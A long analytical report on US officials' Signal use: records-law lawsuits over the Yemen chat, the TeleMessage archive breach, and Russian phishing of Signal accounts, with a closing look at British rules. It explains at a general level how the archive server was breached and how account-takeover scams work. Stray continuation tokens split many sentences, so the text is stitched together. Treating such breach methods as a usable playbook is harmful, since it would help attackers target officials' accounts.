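American Oversight got its first result before any ruling, when Chief Judge James Boasberg brokered an agreement at a March 27 hearing that the officials would make their best efforts to save the messages from March 11 to 15. That day, Treasury staff photographed the phones of Bessent and his aide Dan Katz, and the Pentagon took screenshots of Hegseth's phone. The Pentagon's lawyers later cited those screenshots as proof of compliance, but a judge was hearing a motion about those messages at the time. By mid-April it was clear that some messages were gone from the CIA director's phone as well, according to American Oversight's *Signal Houthi chat messages missing from Ratcliffe’s phone* (2025).

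### Boasberg's ruling of June 20, 2025

In April, American Oversight widened its case to cover other Signal chats. Its amended complaint (American Oversight, 2025) cited the "Defense Team Huddle" group, which Hegseth had reportedly created in January, before he became Defense Secretary. American Oversight then asked for a preliminary injunction. To get this temporary order, it had to show, among other things, that it would probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Boasberg denied most of the request in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

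| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agencies adopt adequate record-keeping rules | Refused | Their written rules already required staff to save such messages |
| Have the attorney general recover deleted messages | Refused | No order could bring them back |
| Make agency heads tell the archivist about chats at risk | Granted | The statute leaves them no choice |
| Make the archivist ask the attorney general to act | Granted | The statute leaves him no choice |
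| Order officials to preserve all Signal messages during the case | Refused | The law offers no such remedy in this kind of suit |

Boasberg first considered the written rules of the five agencies, all of which had included the 20-day rule in their manuals. He read the rules as covering every message about government business, whether it concerned an airstrike or the office holiday party. American Oversight objected that the rules did not explain how to save a Signal message or when staff could use the app. Boasberg agreed that more detail would help but found the rules adequate. He added that officials had followed them without apparent difficulty once he ordered them to save the Yemen chat. That shows only that the rules were workable, and later in the ruling he declined to treat the saving of one leaked chat as evidence that officials were saving the others.

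American Oversight's better argument was that if the head of an agency sets messages to disappear, that is the agency's real policy, whatever its manual requires. Boasberg compared this with two of his earlier cases. In 2018 he let a suit against the Environmental Protection Agency proceed because the plaintiff alleged a system for avoiding records. It alleged that staff had orders not to write down substantive matters or take notes in meetings, and that the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, used alternate phones and had a soundproof booth installed. In 2020 he dismissed a similar claim against Mike Pompeo's State Department because it rested on a few isolated incidents.

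The judge treated the Signal case like the Pompeo case because American Oversight had accused only one person in each agency of deleting records. It had not shown that subordinates copied their bosses or were ordered to delete records. He considered a 2024 case different. In that case, another judge had acted against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for deleting the email accounts of former lower-level employees 30 days after they left, a practice that destroyed a large share of the agency's messages.

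The distinction follows from *Armstrong*, but its result is perverse. A court can stop an agency from emptying the mailboxes of departed junior staff, but it cannot stop a cabinet secretary who acts alone from deleting messages about a war. Boasberg accepted that an agency head's conduct could influence everyone below, but he wanted evidence that it had.

To get an emergency order over the deleted messages, American Oversight had to show that the harm would be irreparable, so it insisted that nobody could ever recover a deleted Signal message. The government's lawyers agreed and argued that an order would therefore achieve nothing. American Oversight then suggested instead that the intelligence agencies might be able to recover the messages, but Boasberg held it to its earlier position.

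He did not rule out every suit over deleted messages. In 2016 the appeals court had let a suit over Hillary Clinton's emails continue because the attorney general might find more of them. In other cases the government had used forensic techniques to retrieve files it had thought lost. American Oversight might have done better by arguing that copies could survive on other participants' phones. White House lawyers compiled a fuller version of the Yemen chat partly from those phones.

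The statute is also weaker on destruction than on theft, because an agency head has to start a recovery action only when someone has "removed" records. If an official takes memos home, the agency head must try to get them back, but if the official shreds them, the agency head only has to report it. The archivist's duty covers both removal and destruction.

American Oversight won on the messages that still existed. The officials did not dispute that Signal use went well beyond the Yemen chat, and they had not persuaded Boasberg that they were saving the other messages. He found that they had probably failed in their duty to report the chats at risk, and that Rubio had probably failed in his duty to seek the attorney general's help. Although the attorney general might refuse to act, a person legally entitled to a procedure can demand it if there is "some possibility" that it will help, and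 the attorney general could tell officials to turn off their auto-delete timers.

Boasberg would not directly order the officials to turn them off. He reasoned that a plaintiff in this kind of suit asks the court to make officials follow the enforcement procedure and has no separate right to the documents. In a Freedom of Information Act suit, by contrast, the plaintiff asks for particular records, so a judge can order the agency to preserve them while the case goes on.

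American Oversight had to post a bond in case the injunction wrongly cost the government money. Boasberg set it at one dollar because the officials had not claimed that obeying the law would cost them anything.

### Rubio as witness, archivist and defendant

The order required the five agency heads to promptly notify Rubio, as archivist, of any Signal chats they knew of that contained federal records at risk of deletion. Rubio then had to ask Attorney General Pam Bondi, a cabinet colleague, to act, and tell Congress that he had asked her. Because Rubio was also Secretary of State and had been in the Yemen chat, he had to report to himself and ask Bondi to act over his own messages.

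Boasberg did not remove this conflict, and noted only that Rubio would need the others' reports to learn about chats he was not in. The legal group Democracy Forward had asked Rubio in a letter on March 26, 2025, to hand the matter to a senior career official, which would have been a modest and sensible precaution.

On April 25, 2025, Jim Byron, Rubio's senior adviser at the National Archives, sent agency heads a memorandum reminding them of their duty to copy messages to an official account and warning them about auto-delete. E Pluribus Unum published the memorandum in *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials that public records on Signal must* (2025). The officials therefore could not plausibly say that nobody had told them the rules, but nobody was willing to act against a cabinet member.

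After the ruling, American Oversight threatened further legal action if the officials delayed, in *Court Orders Rubio to Refer Signalgate Record Violations to Attorney General Bondi* (2025). The government filed a report on its compliance a week later and then asked Boasberg to dismiss the case. American Oversight opposed dismissal only on its two claims about messages that no longer existed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. In September Boasberg asked both sides whether signed declarations confirming the government's report would resolve the case. A week later they told him they might be able to settle.

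The case ended on May 1, 2026, a day after the parties asked to close it, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026) reported. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so American Oversight cannot bring the same claims again. Boasberg's view of the deleted messages therefore remains preliminary, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

The settlement terms seem to have involved disclosure. Raw Story's *Rubio's lawyers retreat in court after denying his Signal war chats set* (2026), summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that several agencies had described their record-keeping practices as part of a settlement. It did not name the case, but *The Atlantic* placed the State Department's change of position in the spring of 2026, which fits this case. If it is the same one, American Oversight obtained an account of how agencies keep their records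 but not the records themselves.

### Thirteen more Signal groups

Democracy Forward got further by making a narrower request. Part of the Freedom of Information Act request it filed on March 26, 2025 sought only the names, members and deletion timers of every Signal group on devices that Rubio and his chief of staff, Michael Needham, used for official business, not the messages themselves. A timer is useful evidence because it stays visible in the app after the messages have been deleted. Democracy Forward sued the Justice, Homeland Security and State departments on May 14, 2025.

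The suit changed the State Department's record-keeping well before it yielded any documents. Democracy Forward asked for the kind of preservation order that Boasberg had said was available in freedom of information cases. The department installed LeapXpert, an archiving service, on Rubio's government phone on July 21, 2025, the day before its reply was due and four months after the Yemen leak.

On June 22, 2026, the department released 16 records, seven of them with redactions. They included undated screenshots from Rubio's and Needham's phones. Gilmour (2026), in *Pete Hegseth and Marco Rubio Stayed on Signal Chats, Records Show*, put the number of previously unreported groups at 13. Democracy Forward's *New Evidence of Potential Unlawful Destruction and Removal of Important Federal Records* (2026) describes the most striking ones:

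| Group | Members | Messages set to delete after |
|---|---|---|
| "SS/APNSA,SD,CJCS" | Rubio, Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 8 hours |
| Name redacted | 17 people, including Vance, Hegseth, Waltz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles | 1 week |
| A thread with "TB" | "TB" and either Rubio or Needham | 1 week |

Other groups had names such as "Iran/Ukraine Planning" and "State USAID". The department withheld several names, saying they would reveal internal deliberations.

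Whether these groups defied the president depends on the dates. In April 2025 Trump told reporters, "I would frankly tell these people not to use Signal." Lauren Harper, who covers secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, calls this an explicit order to the cabinet. The remark reads more like advice, since he prefaced it with "maybe".

At least some of the use came after Trump's remark. The three-man group's name lists job titles, and the first two, Secretary of State and assistant to the president for national security affairs, both belonged to Rubio. He took the second job when Waltz lost it on May 1, 2025, so someone created or renamed the group after that. Democracy Forward infers from court filings that the department took the screenshots in July or August 2025. If so, the eight-hour timer was still on about three months after Trump's remark. Gilmour also reports that a chat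 between Rubio, Needham and Mauricio Claver-Carone, then an envoy for Latin America, continued after the remark.

The screenshots do not show when anyone last wrote in most of the groups, so some may have been inactive. Earlier messages may also have been deleted in the chats where the timer was off, because a member could have switched it off just before the search.

What happened to the messages before July 21 matters more legally. An eight-hour timer leaves very little time to copy messages by hand, and Rubio's government phone had no archiving service until that date. Even the later protection may have had gaps. Some groups listed both an account labelled "S" and one labelled "MR", probably both Rubio's, and another entry reads "DC Phone". Democracy Forward suggests that he had been using a personal phone and added the government one after the courts took an interest. That is a guess,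 but the duplicate accounts need an explanation.

Department officials had meanwhile made a stronger claim in sworn declarations in July and September 2025, stating that Rubio "does not use" automatic deletion when sending messages that may include federal records. This wording allowed for the possibility that another member had set the timer or that the chats contained only trivia. But according to the *Atlantic* article, which beSpacific's *Marco Rubio’s Disappearing Signal Chat* excerpts at length, Rubio himself turned on disappearing messages in a chat with other senior officials about two months after the September declaration. The article relied on one anonymous person familiar with the exchange. A department official disputed that Rubio made a practice of it but could not address that instance.

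By the spring of 2026 the department had stopped making the claim. Raw Story reported that it instead told the settling parties that an application on Rubio's device collected his messages "even if those messages otherwise have a deletion timeline setting enabled". This is a better answer if the software worked, because legal compliance depends on whether a copy exists, but it does not account for messages deleted before the application was installed.

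The disclosures also weaken a premise of the 2025 ruling. Boasberg treated the deletions as the habit of one person in each agency because American Oversight had alleged only that. The screenshots show at least four other State Department officials using Signal, but they don't show that these officials deleted federal records. A plaintiff with this evidence would have had a better chance of proving an unwritten policy.

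On June 29, 2026, Democracy Forward asked the new acting archivist, Edward Forst, to start enforcement by July 10. The group also questioned Caine's statement at his Senate confirmation hearing that he had always used the proper channels. That accusation is weak, because the hearing was on April 1, 2025, before he became chairman, and a timer on a later chat does not show that anyone shared classified information there. Caine's spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that he used Signal for administrative and coordinating matters, within Defense Department rules, and did not share classified information on it. The White House called the records "old news" and Signal an approved app, though approval to use an app does not determine who keeps the messages.

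### The White House and the Presidential Records Act

The Federal Records Act disputes were about officials who ignored a law that their agencies accepted. In 2026 the White House went further and rejected the Presidential Records Act, which governs its own papers. It relied on the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion that Trump "need not further comply" with the act.

American Oversight and the American Historical Association, the groups that sued, told the court that the administration would not promise to preserve all presidential records during the case, including those on personal devices and encrypted apps. American Oversight reports that Judge Bates's injunction of May 20 took effect at 9 a.m. on May 26. The injunction binds the National Security Council, the other White House offices, and the US DOGE Service, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led. The offices had to send the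 order to their employees and tell the court by May 28 what they had done to comply.

Bates could grant broader relief than Boasberg largely because the White House had put its position in writing. Its guidance made preservation optional, whereas in Boasberg's case the agencies' manuals required what the plaintiffs wanted, but agency leaders ignored them. Courts can block a written policy much more easily than a habit, so an administration that announces it will not keep its messages is more exposed to a court order than one that quietly deletes them.

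In March 2025, the White House produced a policy telling DOGE staff to keep their Signal messages, according to American Oversight's *The Trump Administration’s Use of Signal and Other Ephemeral Messaging Platforms*. The policy described turning off auto-delete as helpful but did not require it. It was dated the day after American Oversight asked a court to order DOGE to preserve records.

The outcome of the administration's appeal will affect the group chats at issue in the earlier lawsuits. Rubio's two jobs fall under different records acts, and when a group's name gives him both titles, it is not obvious which act applies to a given message. If the administration wins, officials who also hold White House jobs will have a reason to claim that their messages are White House records.

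### The argument for disappearing messages

Officials have a reasonable case for using Signal, and much of it concerns speed. Rubio, Hegseth and Caine, who run the country's diplomacy and armed forces, may need to coordinate for two minutes while in different time zones and away from a classified terminal. If they used their group only to arrange secure calls, as Caine's spokesperson implies, historians have lost little.

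Speed is a reason to use Signal, but not to set a timer that deletes messages. LeapXpert, an archiving service, copies messages in the background, so it does not slow officials down. *The Atlantic* asked the State Department why Rubio would turn on disappearing messages if his phone saved everything, and the department did not answer. A good reason would be that the timer limits what a thief or spy can read on a stolen phone, while the archive keeps the record. That defense requires an archiving service on the phone from the start, and the department says only that "some" officials have the software on their government phones.

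An adviser who fears publication may keep quiet or say only what the president wants to hear. Vance, for example, might not have told his colleagues that the Yemen strikes were a mistake if he had expected a newspaper to publish his words. Nobody can measure how much good advice is lost this way.

The law already allows for officials' need to speak candidly. Agencies can withhold internal deliberations from people who request records, as the State Department did even with the names of Signal groups, and presidential papers stay closed for years. Officials can also talk in person or by telephone if they document what they decide. These protections are imperfect, because messages leak and courts sometimes order disclosure. Still, delaying disclosure for some years addresses most of the concern about candour, whereas deleting messages after eight hours also keeps them from inspectors general,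 judges and the officials' own successors.

The timer deletes messages from every participant's phone, so a message survives only if someone captures it first. That makes the claim that somebody else will have a copy the least convincing defense. The Yemen strike schedule reached the public through Goldberg. When Lindsey Halligan, then the interim US attorney in eastern Virginia, wrote to a journalist on Signal about a criminal case, she set her messages to vanish eight hours after reading. Lawfare could publish them because its editor had taken screenshots. The public knows about these chats because they included outsiders, which most government chats do not.

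The government has also argued the opposite, telling Boasberg that he should deny relief because chats nobody had preserved were permanently lost. A copy on another official's phone would not satisfy each agency's duty to keep its own records, and under the Kissinger ruling a requester usually could not make the agency retrieve it.

### Raskin's letters and the new Congress

Congress is the remaining body that can enforce federal records laws. On November 20, 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, published letters to the heads of the Justice Department, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Bureau of Prisons. He demanded that they preserve communications on outside messaging apps and investigate whether anyone had deleted official records.

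His main example was a Signal exchange between the FBI's general counsel and an associate of the president's son Donald Trump Jr. They discussed a potential or ongoing investigation into healthcare fraud, according to *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Puts DOJ, FBI, DHS, ICE, and Bureau of Prisons* (2026) adds that the chat was set to delete messages after one week, which it calls a likely violation of federal law.

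One exchange cannot establish the "widespread destruction" that Raskin alleges. It does not prove that this record is missing from the FBI's files, since the general counsel could have forwarded a copy before the week was up. The conversation itself may be the more serious concern. If Raskin's account is right, the FBI's top lawyer discussed a criminal investigation with a private associate of the president's family, on a channel that would normally have left no record.

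The Justice Department replied that it "follows all legal requirements" for managing federal records about its official functions and decisions. The other four agencies had not responded to the Associated Press when it published its report that day.

As a member of the minority, Raskin cannot compel anyone to hand over documents. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and he is due to become the committee's chairman. House committees can subpoena documents and testimony, and they commonly let their chairmen issue subpoenas without a separate vote. Raskin could use subpoenas to get surviving copies of messages, archive logs and Signal settings, and to question participants under oath about what the deleted messages said. His letters also make future deletions riskier, because an official who destroys evidence after a warning will find it harder to claim ignorance,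 and obstructing a congressional inquiry is a crime.

Forcing a reluctant official to comply is harder. The House can vote to hold someone in contempt, but the decision to prosecute rests with the Justice Department, which is one of the agencies Raskin is investigating. The House can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The same committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A two-year delay would take Raskin's inquiry to the end of the new Congress. He may get quicker results from people outside government, such as the Trump Jr. associate, who have their own copies and a weaker claim to executive privilege.

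## The TeleMessage breach and attacks on officials' accounts

An archiving service lets officials use Signal and still keep lawful records, but it makes another copy of every message, which also has to be protected. In May 2025, hackers broke into the server of TeleMessage, the archiving service that Michael Waltz used in his last days as national security adviser. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption all the way to the archive, but the hackers found readable messages.

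TeleMessage is an Israeli company that sells modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to banks and government agencies. Smarsh, a firm in Portland, Oregon, bought it in 2024, according to 404 Media. A Reuters photograph taken at a cabinet meeting on April 30, 2025, showed TeleMessage's version of Signal on Waltz's phone, including what appeared to be chats with JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Tulsi Gabbard.

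The White House has not said when Waltz started using it. Senator Ron Wyden wrote in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) that he thought the White House had adopted it after the Yemen chat, when lawsuits reminded officials to keep their messages. The security researcher Micah Lee thought officials might have had it since January, in which case TeleMessage would have collected the Yemen chat too. Wyden's account seems more likely, because White House lawyers later pieced that chat together from participants' phones and published material, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had a full archive.

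### From the phone to the archive

TeleMessage had posted the source code of its Android app on its website. In *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*, Lee (2025) used the code to trace what happens to a message.

Suppose an aide using ordinary Signal writes to a general using the TeleMessage version. The aide's phone encrypts the message, Signal's server relays it, and the general's phone decrypts it, as usual. The TeleMessage app connects to Signal's own servers and looks almost identical to Signal, so the aide can't tell that the general is archiving the conversation.

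The app then saves a copy of the decrypted message in a separate database on the general's phone, labeled "WaitingToBeDelivered". A background task sends the waiting copies to TeleMessage's archive server, which ran in Amazon's cloud in northern Virginia. The server looks up where the general's employer wants its records and forwards the copy by email or file transfer. Customers who archive in Microsoft 365 collect their copies once a day instead.

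| Where the message is | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Travelling between the two phones | Nobody else |
| On the general's phone | The general and the TeleMessage app |
| On TeleMessage's server | TeleMessage and anyone who breaks in |
| In the employer's archive | Whoever the employer gives access |

The app was better than plain Signal for keeping records. It also recorded edits and deletions, so users could not get rid of a message by erasing it from their phones.

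TeleMessage's marketing promised "End-to-End encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive", but the app sent the server messages already decrypted on the phone. According to Wyden's letter, a Smarsh executive told the *New York Times* that "We do not de-encrypt". That may have been literally true of the server, which had nothing to decrypt, but it would have misled any customer who took it as a promise of secrecy.

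Lee had only read the Android code, without running it, and assumed that the iPhone version worked the same way. The stolen data removed most of the doubt because it included a readable Signal message whose encryption setting was "DO_NOTHING". NIST's *CVE-2025-47729 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also records that the archive held readable copies, contrary to TeleMessage's documentation.

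### Twenty minutes on May 4

The server had a diagnostic page that produced a heap dump, a copy of whatever a program has in memory at that moment, which engineers use to find faults. TeleMessage had left the page open to the internet, so anyone with the address could download one without a password. Because the server handled messages as readable text, the files contained readable text.

Neither mistake alone would have exposed the text of the messages. If the phones had encrypted each copy with a key that the server did not have, the open page would have revealed only names, phone numbers and times.

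*The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* (Lee and Cox, 2025) quotes the hacker as saying that the break-in took "about 15-20 minutes". The files also contained usernames and passwords, which the hacker used to log in to TeleMessage's administration panel. One screen listed names, phone numbers and email addresses of Customs and Border Protection staff, and its counter showed 747 entries. Lee and Cox phoned some of the numbers and confirmed one person's name and employer. A second hacker broke in separately and took what NBC News called a large cache of files. TeleMessage suspended its service on May 5.

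Two weeks later Distributed Denial of Secrets, a nonprofit that archives leaked documents, released 410 gigabytes of the files. It shares them only with journalists and researchers because they contain so much personal information, according to *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (2025) by Lee, a member of the group.

He extracted 60,012 messages, including some duplicates, and described them in *TeleMessage customers include DC Police, Andreessen Horowitz, JP Morgan, and hundreds more* (2025). Of these, 36,388 were readable and the other 23,624 were or appeared to be encrypted. Most came from WhatsApp, and he could identify only 141 as Signal messages. Sign-in records included 26 email addresses at Customs and Border Protection, ten at the government's development finance agency, two at the Secret Service and one at the White House.

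Reuters' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole government data* identified more than 60 government users, including disaster responders, diplomatic staff and at least one White House employee. Reuters found nothing clearly sensitive in the material it reviewed, though some chats touched on senior officials' travel. One group seemed to handle press logistics for a presidential event at the Vatican, and another discussed an official trip to Jordan.

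Neither Reuters nor Lee found messages from Waltz or cabinet members, and the first hacker had not obtained any. This is weak evidence that their messages were never exposed, because the files are snapshots from one Sunday, three days after Waltz lost his job, and about 80 percent of the messages date from that month. Nobody has established how long the diagnostic page had been open or who else had found it. The hacker told Lee and Cox that anyone could have found the flaw.

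Even a snapshot without secrets is useful to a spy, because it shows who talks to whom. Lee's files contain 44,503 senders and recipients, with names for 17,377 of them. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency specialist, told Reuters that this kind of information alone amounted to "top-tier intelligence access". Signal itself could reveal much less. When a US grand jury demanded data on four phone numbers in October 2026, only one had an account, and Signal handed over the time it was created and the date it last connected, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

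### What the agencies did

Customs and Border Protection disabled TeleMessage and began an investigation. The Secret Service told Reuters that a small subset of its employees had used the product and that it was reviewing the matter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency said it had "no evidence" that anyone had compromised its information, and did not reply when Reuters sent it copies of its internal messages. The State Department did not respond. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had tried the software in 2024 and decided it did not fit the agency's needs.

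On May 12, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that hackers are known to exploit. Agencies had until June 2 to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product. SecurityWeek pointed out that users could do little except stop using it, because the fault was on TeleMessage's server. The service had already been offline for a week, so the order mattered mainly if TeleMessage came back. CISA did not list the open diagnostic page as a separate flaw until July 1, according to NIST.

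In his May 6 letter, Wyden asked Attorney General Pam Bondi for two investigations. One would examine whether TeleMessage had broken the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from contractors that knowingly cheat it. TeleMessage's advertising about its encryption is good initial evidence for that case, but the government would also have to prove that the company knew the claim was false and that the claim influenced the purchase. It is not publicly clear whether the Justice Department opened either investigation.

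In his other request, about spying, Wyden asked whether TeleMessage's foreign staff could read US officials' messages, and whether Israel's government had received any or had influenced the design. TeleMessage's founder, Guy Levit, had previously worked in a technical unit of Israeli military intelligence. Lee found no evidence that TeleMessage shared messages with Israel, but the design would have made it easy, and an agency should not have to rely on a supplier choosing not to share them.

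Wyden also argued that someone should have discovered the weakness long before the app was on the national security adviser's phone. According to Distributed Denial of Secrets, the federal government was using TeleMessage by February 2023, so agencies under two presidents had the chance to ask who could read the messages on the server.

### Can an agency archive encrypted messages safely?

Lee and Cox concluded from the breach that an archiving product cannot properly preserve the security of an app like Signal. Wyden wrote more cautiously that adding record-keeping to Signal without significantly weakening it "was always going to be difficult".

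Lee and Cox are right that an archive adds a reader who is not in the chat. The law requires this extra reader because a record that no inspector or judge could open would be useless. But the law does not require the company that carries the copy to be able to read it too.

Some of the WhatsApp entries in TeleMessage's files reached the server encrypted, which suggests another way to archive messages. Each came with an encrypted one-time key and a reference to the public key used to encrypt it. In this standard design, the sending device encrypts the message with the one-time key, then encrypts that key so that only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. If only the customer holds the private key, someone who hacks the server can't read the messages. Lee could not work out who held the keys, and he found private keys of unknown purpose in the stolen memory. Still, TeleMessage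 evidently had a way to encrypt archived messages and did not use it for the Signal message he published.

Agencies have at least three alternatives, and all of them cost something.

| Approach | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Archive keys that the agency holds | The phone encrypts each copy with the agency's public key before uploading it | The vendor can't search the archive, and the agency has to guard the private key |
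| Capture on a managed device | The agency links a computer it controls to the official's account and exports messages from it | The computer holds readable messages, and the official can unlink it |
| A government-run messenger | The government runs the servers, checks who users are and sets the retention rules | Outsiders are hard to include, and the government has to maintain the software |

Agency-held keys would have prevented the worst of the TeleMessage breach with the least change to how officials work. But they weaken one of Signal's protections, the constant discarding of old message keys, because an archive needs a key that still works years later. A thief who gets that key can read everything encrypted with it. An agency can limit the damage by changing keys every month and keeping the old private keys on equipment with no internet connection.

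Lee found that TeleMessage's app was almost impossible to install except on a phone enrolled in an organisation's management system, but managing the phone did not protect messages once they left it. Linking an agency computer to an official's Signal account keeps Signal's encryption intact on the way to the archive, because Signal treats the computer as one of the official's own devices. But the computer must export each message before any timer deletes it, and it cannot capture anything the official sends from another account.

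Government-run messengers work better for communication within a government than with people outside it. France has offered its civil servants one, called Tchap, since 2019. Soon after its launch, the security researcher Baptiste Robert created an account without a government email address, so official ownership does not guarantee good software. The more lasting problem is that outsiders may not be able to use the official tool. The Pentagon's regional commands already had tools that some foreign partners could not use, and a minister who urgently needs to reach a foreign counterpart will probably go back to Signal or WhatsApp.

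### Why US agencies recommended encrypted apps

Officials used Signal freely even though the government had barred them from using it for much of their work, partly because the government had also recommended apps like it. In 2024 US officials discovered that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies. The hackers took large numbers of call records and intercepted the calls or texts of a smaller group of people in government and politics.

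An ordinary text message is encrypted between the phone and the mast, but the phone company's equipment removes that encryption, so hackers who control the equipment can read the text. If the message were sent through Signal, which is end-to-end encrypted, the same hackers would see that the phone was connecting to Signal but could not read the message.

In December 2024, CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, and named Signal as an example. When the FBI and CISA warned about attacks on Signal accounts in 2026, they still listed the guidance as further reading.

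The recommendation was sound, because Signal protects messages much better than texting does when a phone company has been compromised. But a Pentagon official could follow it and still break the department's rule against putting nonpublic information on the app. According to The Moscow Times (2026), a Pentagon memo warned staff against using Signal because of Russian hackers in March 2025, the month of the Yemen strikes.

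### Russian attacks on Signal accounts

Those hackers target users rather than the encryption, which makes sense because the encryption is very good. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved encryption properties of Signal's code for one-to-one chats. The proofs do not cover group chats, and they do not protect a user who gives a login code to a stranger.

In March, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) described two methods hackers were using to target accounts. By late June the hackers had added a third, according to the agencies' *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026).

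| Method | What the victim does | What the hacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a device | Opens a link or scans a code, apparently from a contact | A second device on the account, while the victim keeps using it |
| Taking over the account | Gives a verification code and PIN to a fake support account | The account itself, which the victim loses |
| Stealing the backup | Turns on Signal's backups and pastes the recovery key into a chat | Old private and group messages, and potentially the account |

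Linking a device is the hardest attack to notice because the victim's account keeps working. Stealing the recovery key does the most lasting damage. The key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same number. Generating a new key invalidates the old one, but the hackers keep any backup they have already downloaded. One fake message warned of hackers who link devices to other people's accounts, then gave the reader steps that would hand over a backup.

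According to the March announcement, the campaign gave the hackers access to thousands of accounts worldwide. Their targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. In June the FBI attributed the campaign to people acting for the Russian military and to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who work with the country's border guards. The FBI did not explain in its June announcement how it identified them.

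European agencies had described the same campaign earlier. In February, Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity office jointly warned of attacks on politicians, soldiers, diplomats and investigative journalists, as reported in Heise's *Attack via Signal*. In March, the Dutch intelligence services confirmed that the victims included Dutch government employees. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026), the hackers had probably obtained sensitive information.

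Germany has the best-known victims. Correctiv (2026) named Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice-president of the foreign intelligence service. Bundestag president Julia Klöckner was apparently also deceived, according to Heise's *Signal phishing warning*. A government spokesperson said the targets included two ministers, and the hackers also targeted Chancellor Friedrich Merz, though nobody has confirmed that they succeeded, according to Security Affairs' *Signal Phishing Campaign Targets German Officials in Suspected Russian Operation*. Federal prosecutors had been investigating since mid-February.

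Issel and Dom (2026) reported in *Germany suspects Russia of Signal phishing attacks targeting politicians* that German media estimated the hackers had compromised at least 300 political figures' accounts. The government did not give a number. It said it presumed the campaign came from Russia, which has repeatedly denied involvement in such attacks.

The number of hijacked accounts understates the exposure, since one hijacked account lets hackers read every group its owner belongs to. The Dutch services told users to check group member lists for anyone who appears twice, which can mean that a victim has opened a new account while a hacker still controls the old one. Hackers sometimes rename a stolen account "Deleted account" so that nobody asks about it. Signal shows the group a notice when an account is renamed, but not when one is actually deleted.

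Governments disagree about what officials should do. Peter Reesink, the director of Dutch military intelligence, said that nobody should use Signal or WhatsApp for classified, confidential or sensitive information. Andrea Lindholz, a vice-president of the German Bundestag, rejected a ban and wanted members to decide for themselves. Members also discussed restricting Signal's desktop version on parliamentary computers. Blocking all linked devices would stop the attack that is hardest to notice of the three, but it would also prevent an agency from archiving messages through a linked computer.

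The FBI and CISA advised users to turn on disappearing messages. They added that people with employer-issued devices should first check that the setting is lawful and that their records policy allows it.

### Fake officials

Attackers can impersonate an official by creating a new account instead of stealing an existing one. In mid-June 2025, someone created a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate the Secretary of State. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people, according to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*.

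That May, the FBI had warned about people posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After building some trust, the impostors suggested moving to another messaging platform and sent a link that gave them access to the target's account. In December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such activity back to 2023 and reported that the impostors had also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances.

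Signal users choose their own display names, and the app does not check whether an account called Marco Rubio belongs to him. A government messenger could link each account to a staff directory. Rubio did use Signal for government business, which probably made the impersonation more believable, since a foreign minister had no reason to find such a message odd. The FBI advised confirming an unexpected approach by calling a number found independently. A foreign ministry can do that easily, but people are less likely to bother when senior officials routinely contact them from unofficial accounts.

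Impostors also do better when they know whom to approach and who works together. In October 2026, a leak at the Department of Homeland Security exposed contact details of intelligence staff. *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that these details could help spies or criminals send the staff convincing messages. The TeleMessage files hold similar material, including group memberships, and the affected officials cannot retrieve any copies the two hackers kept.

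## Ministers' and leaders' messages in Britain and the European Union

British rules, unlike the Pentagon's, let ministers and officials use WhatsApp for much government business. British disputes are therefore more about which messages the government should have kept, and who decides, than about whether a minister should have used the app. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has faced similar questions over its president's text messages to the head of Pfizer.

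### The British rules

Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information that a public body holds, or that someone else holds for it, even on a private phone. According to Political Quarterly, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the act, has said so explicitly since Michael Gove, then education secretary, tried to avoid the act by using private email. The act makes it a crime to destroy information to keep it from someone who has asked for it, but does not require officials to keep information that nobody has asked for yet.

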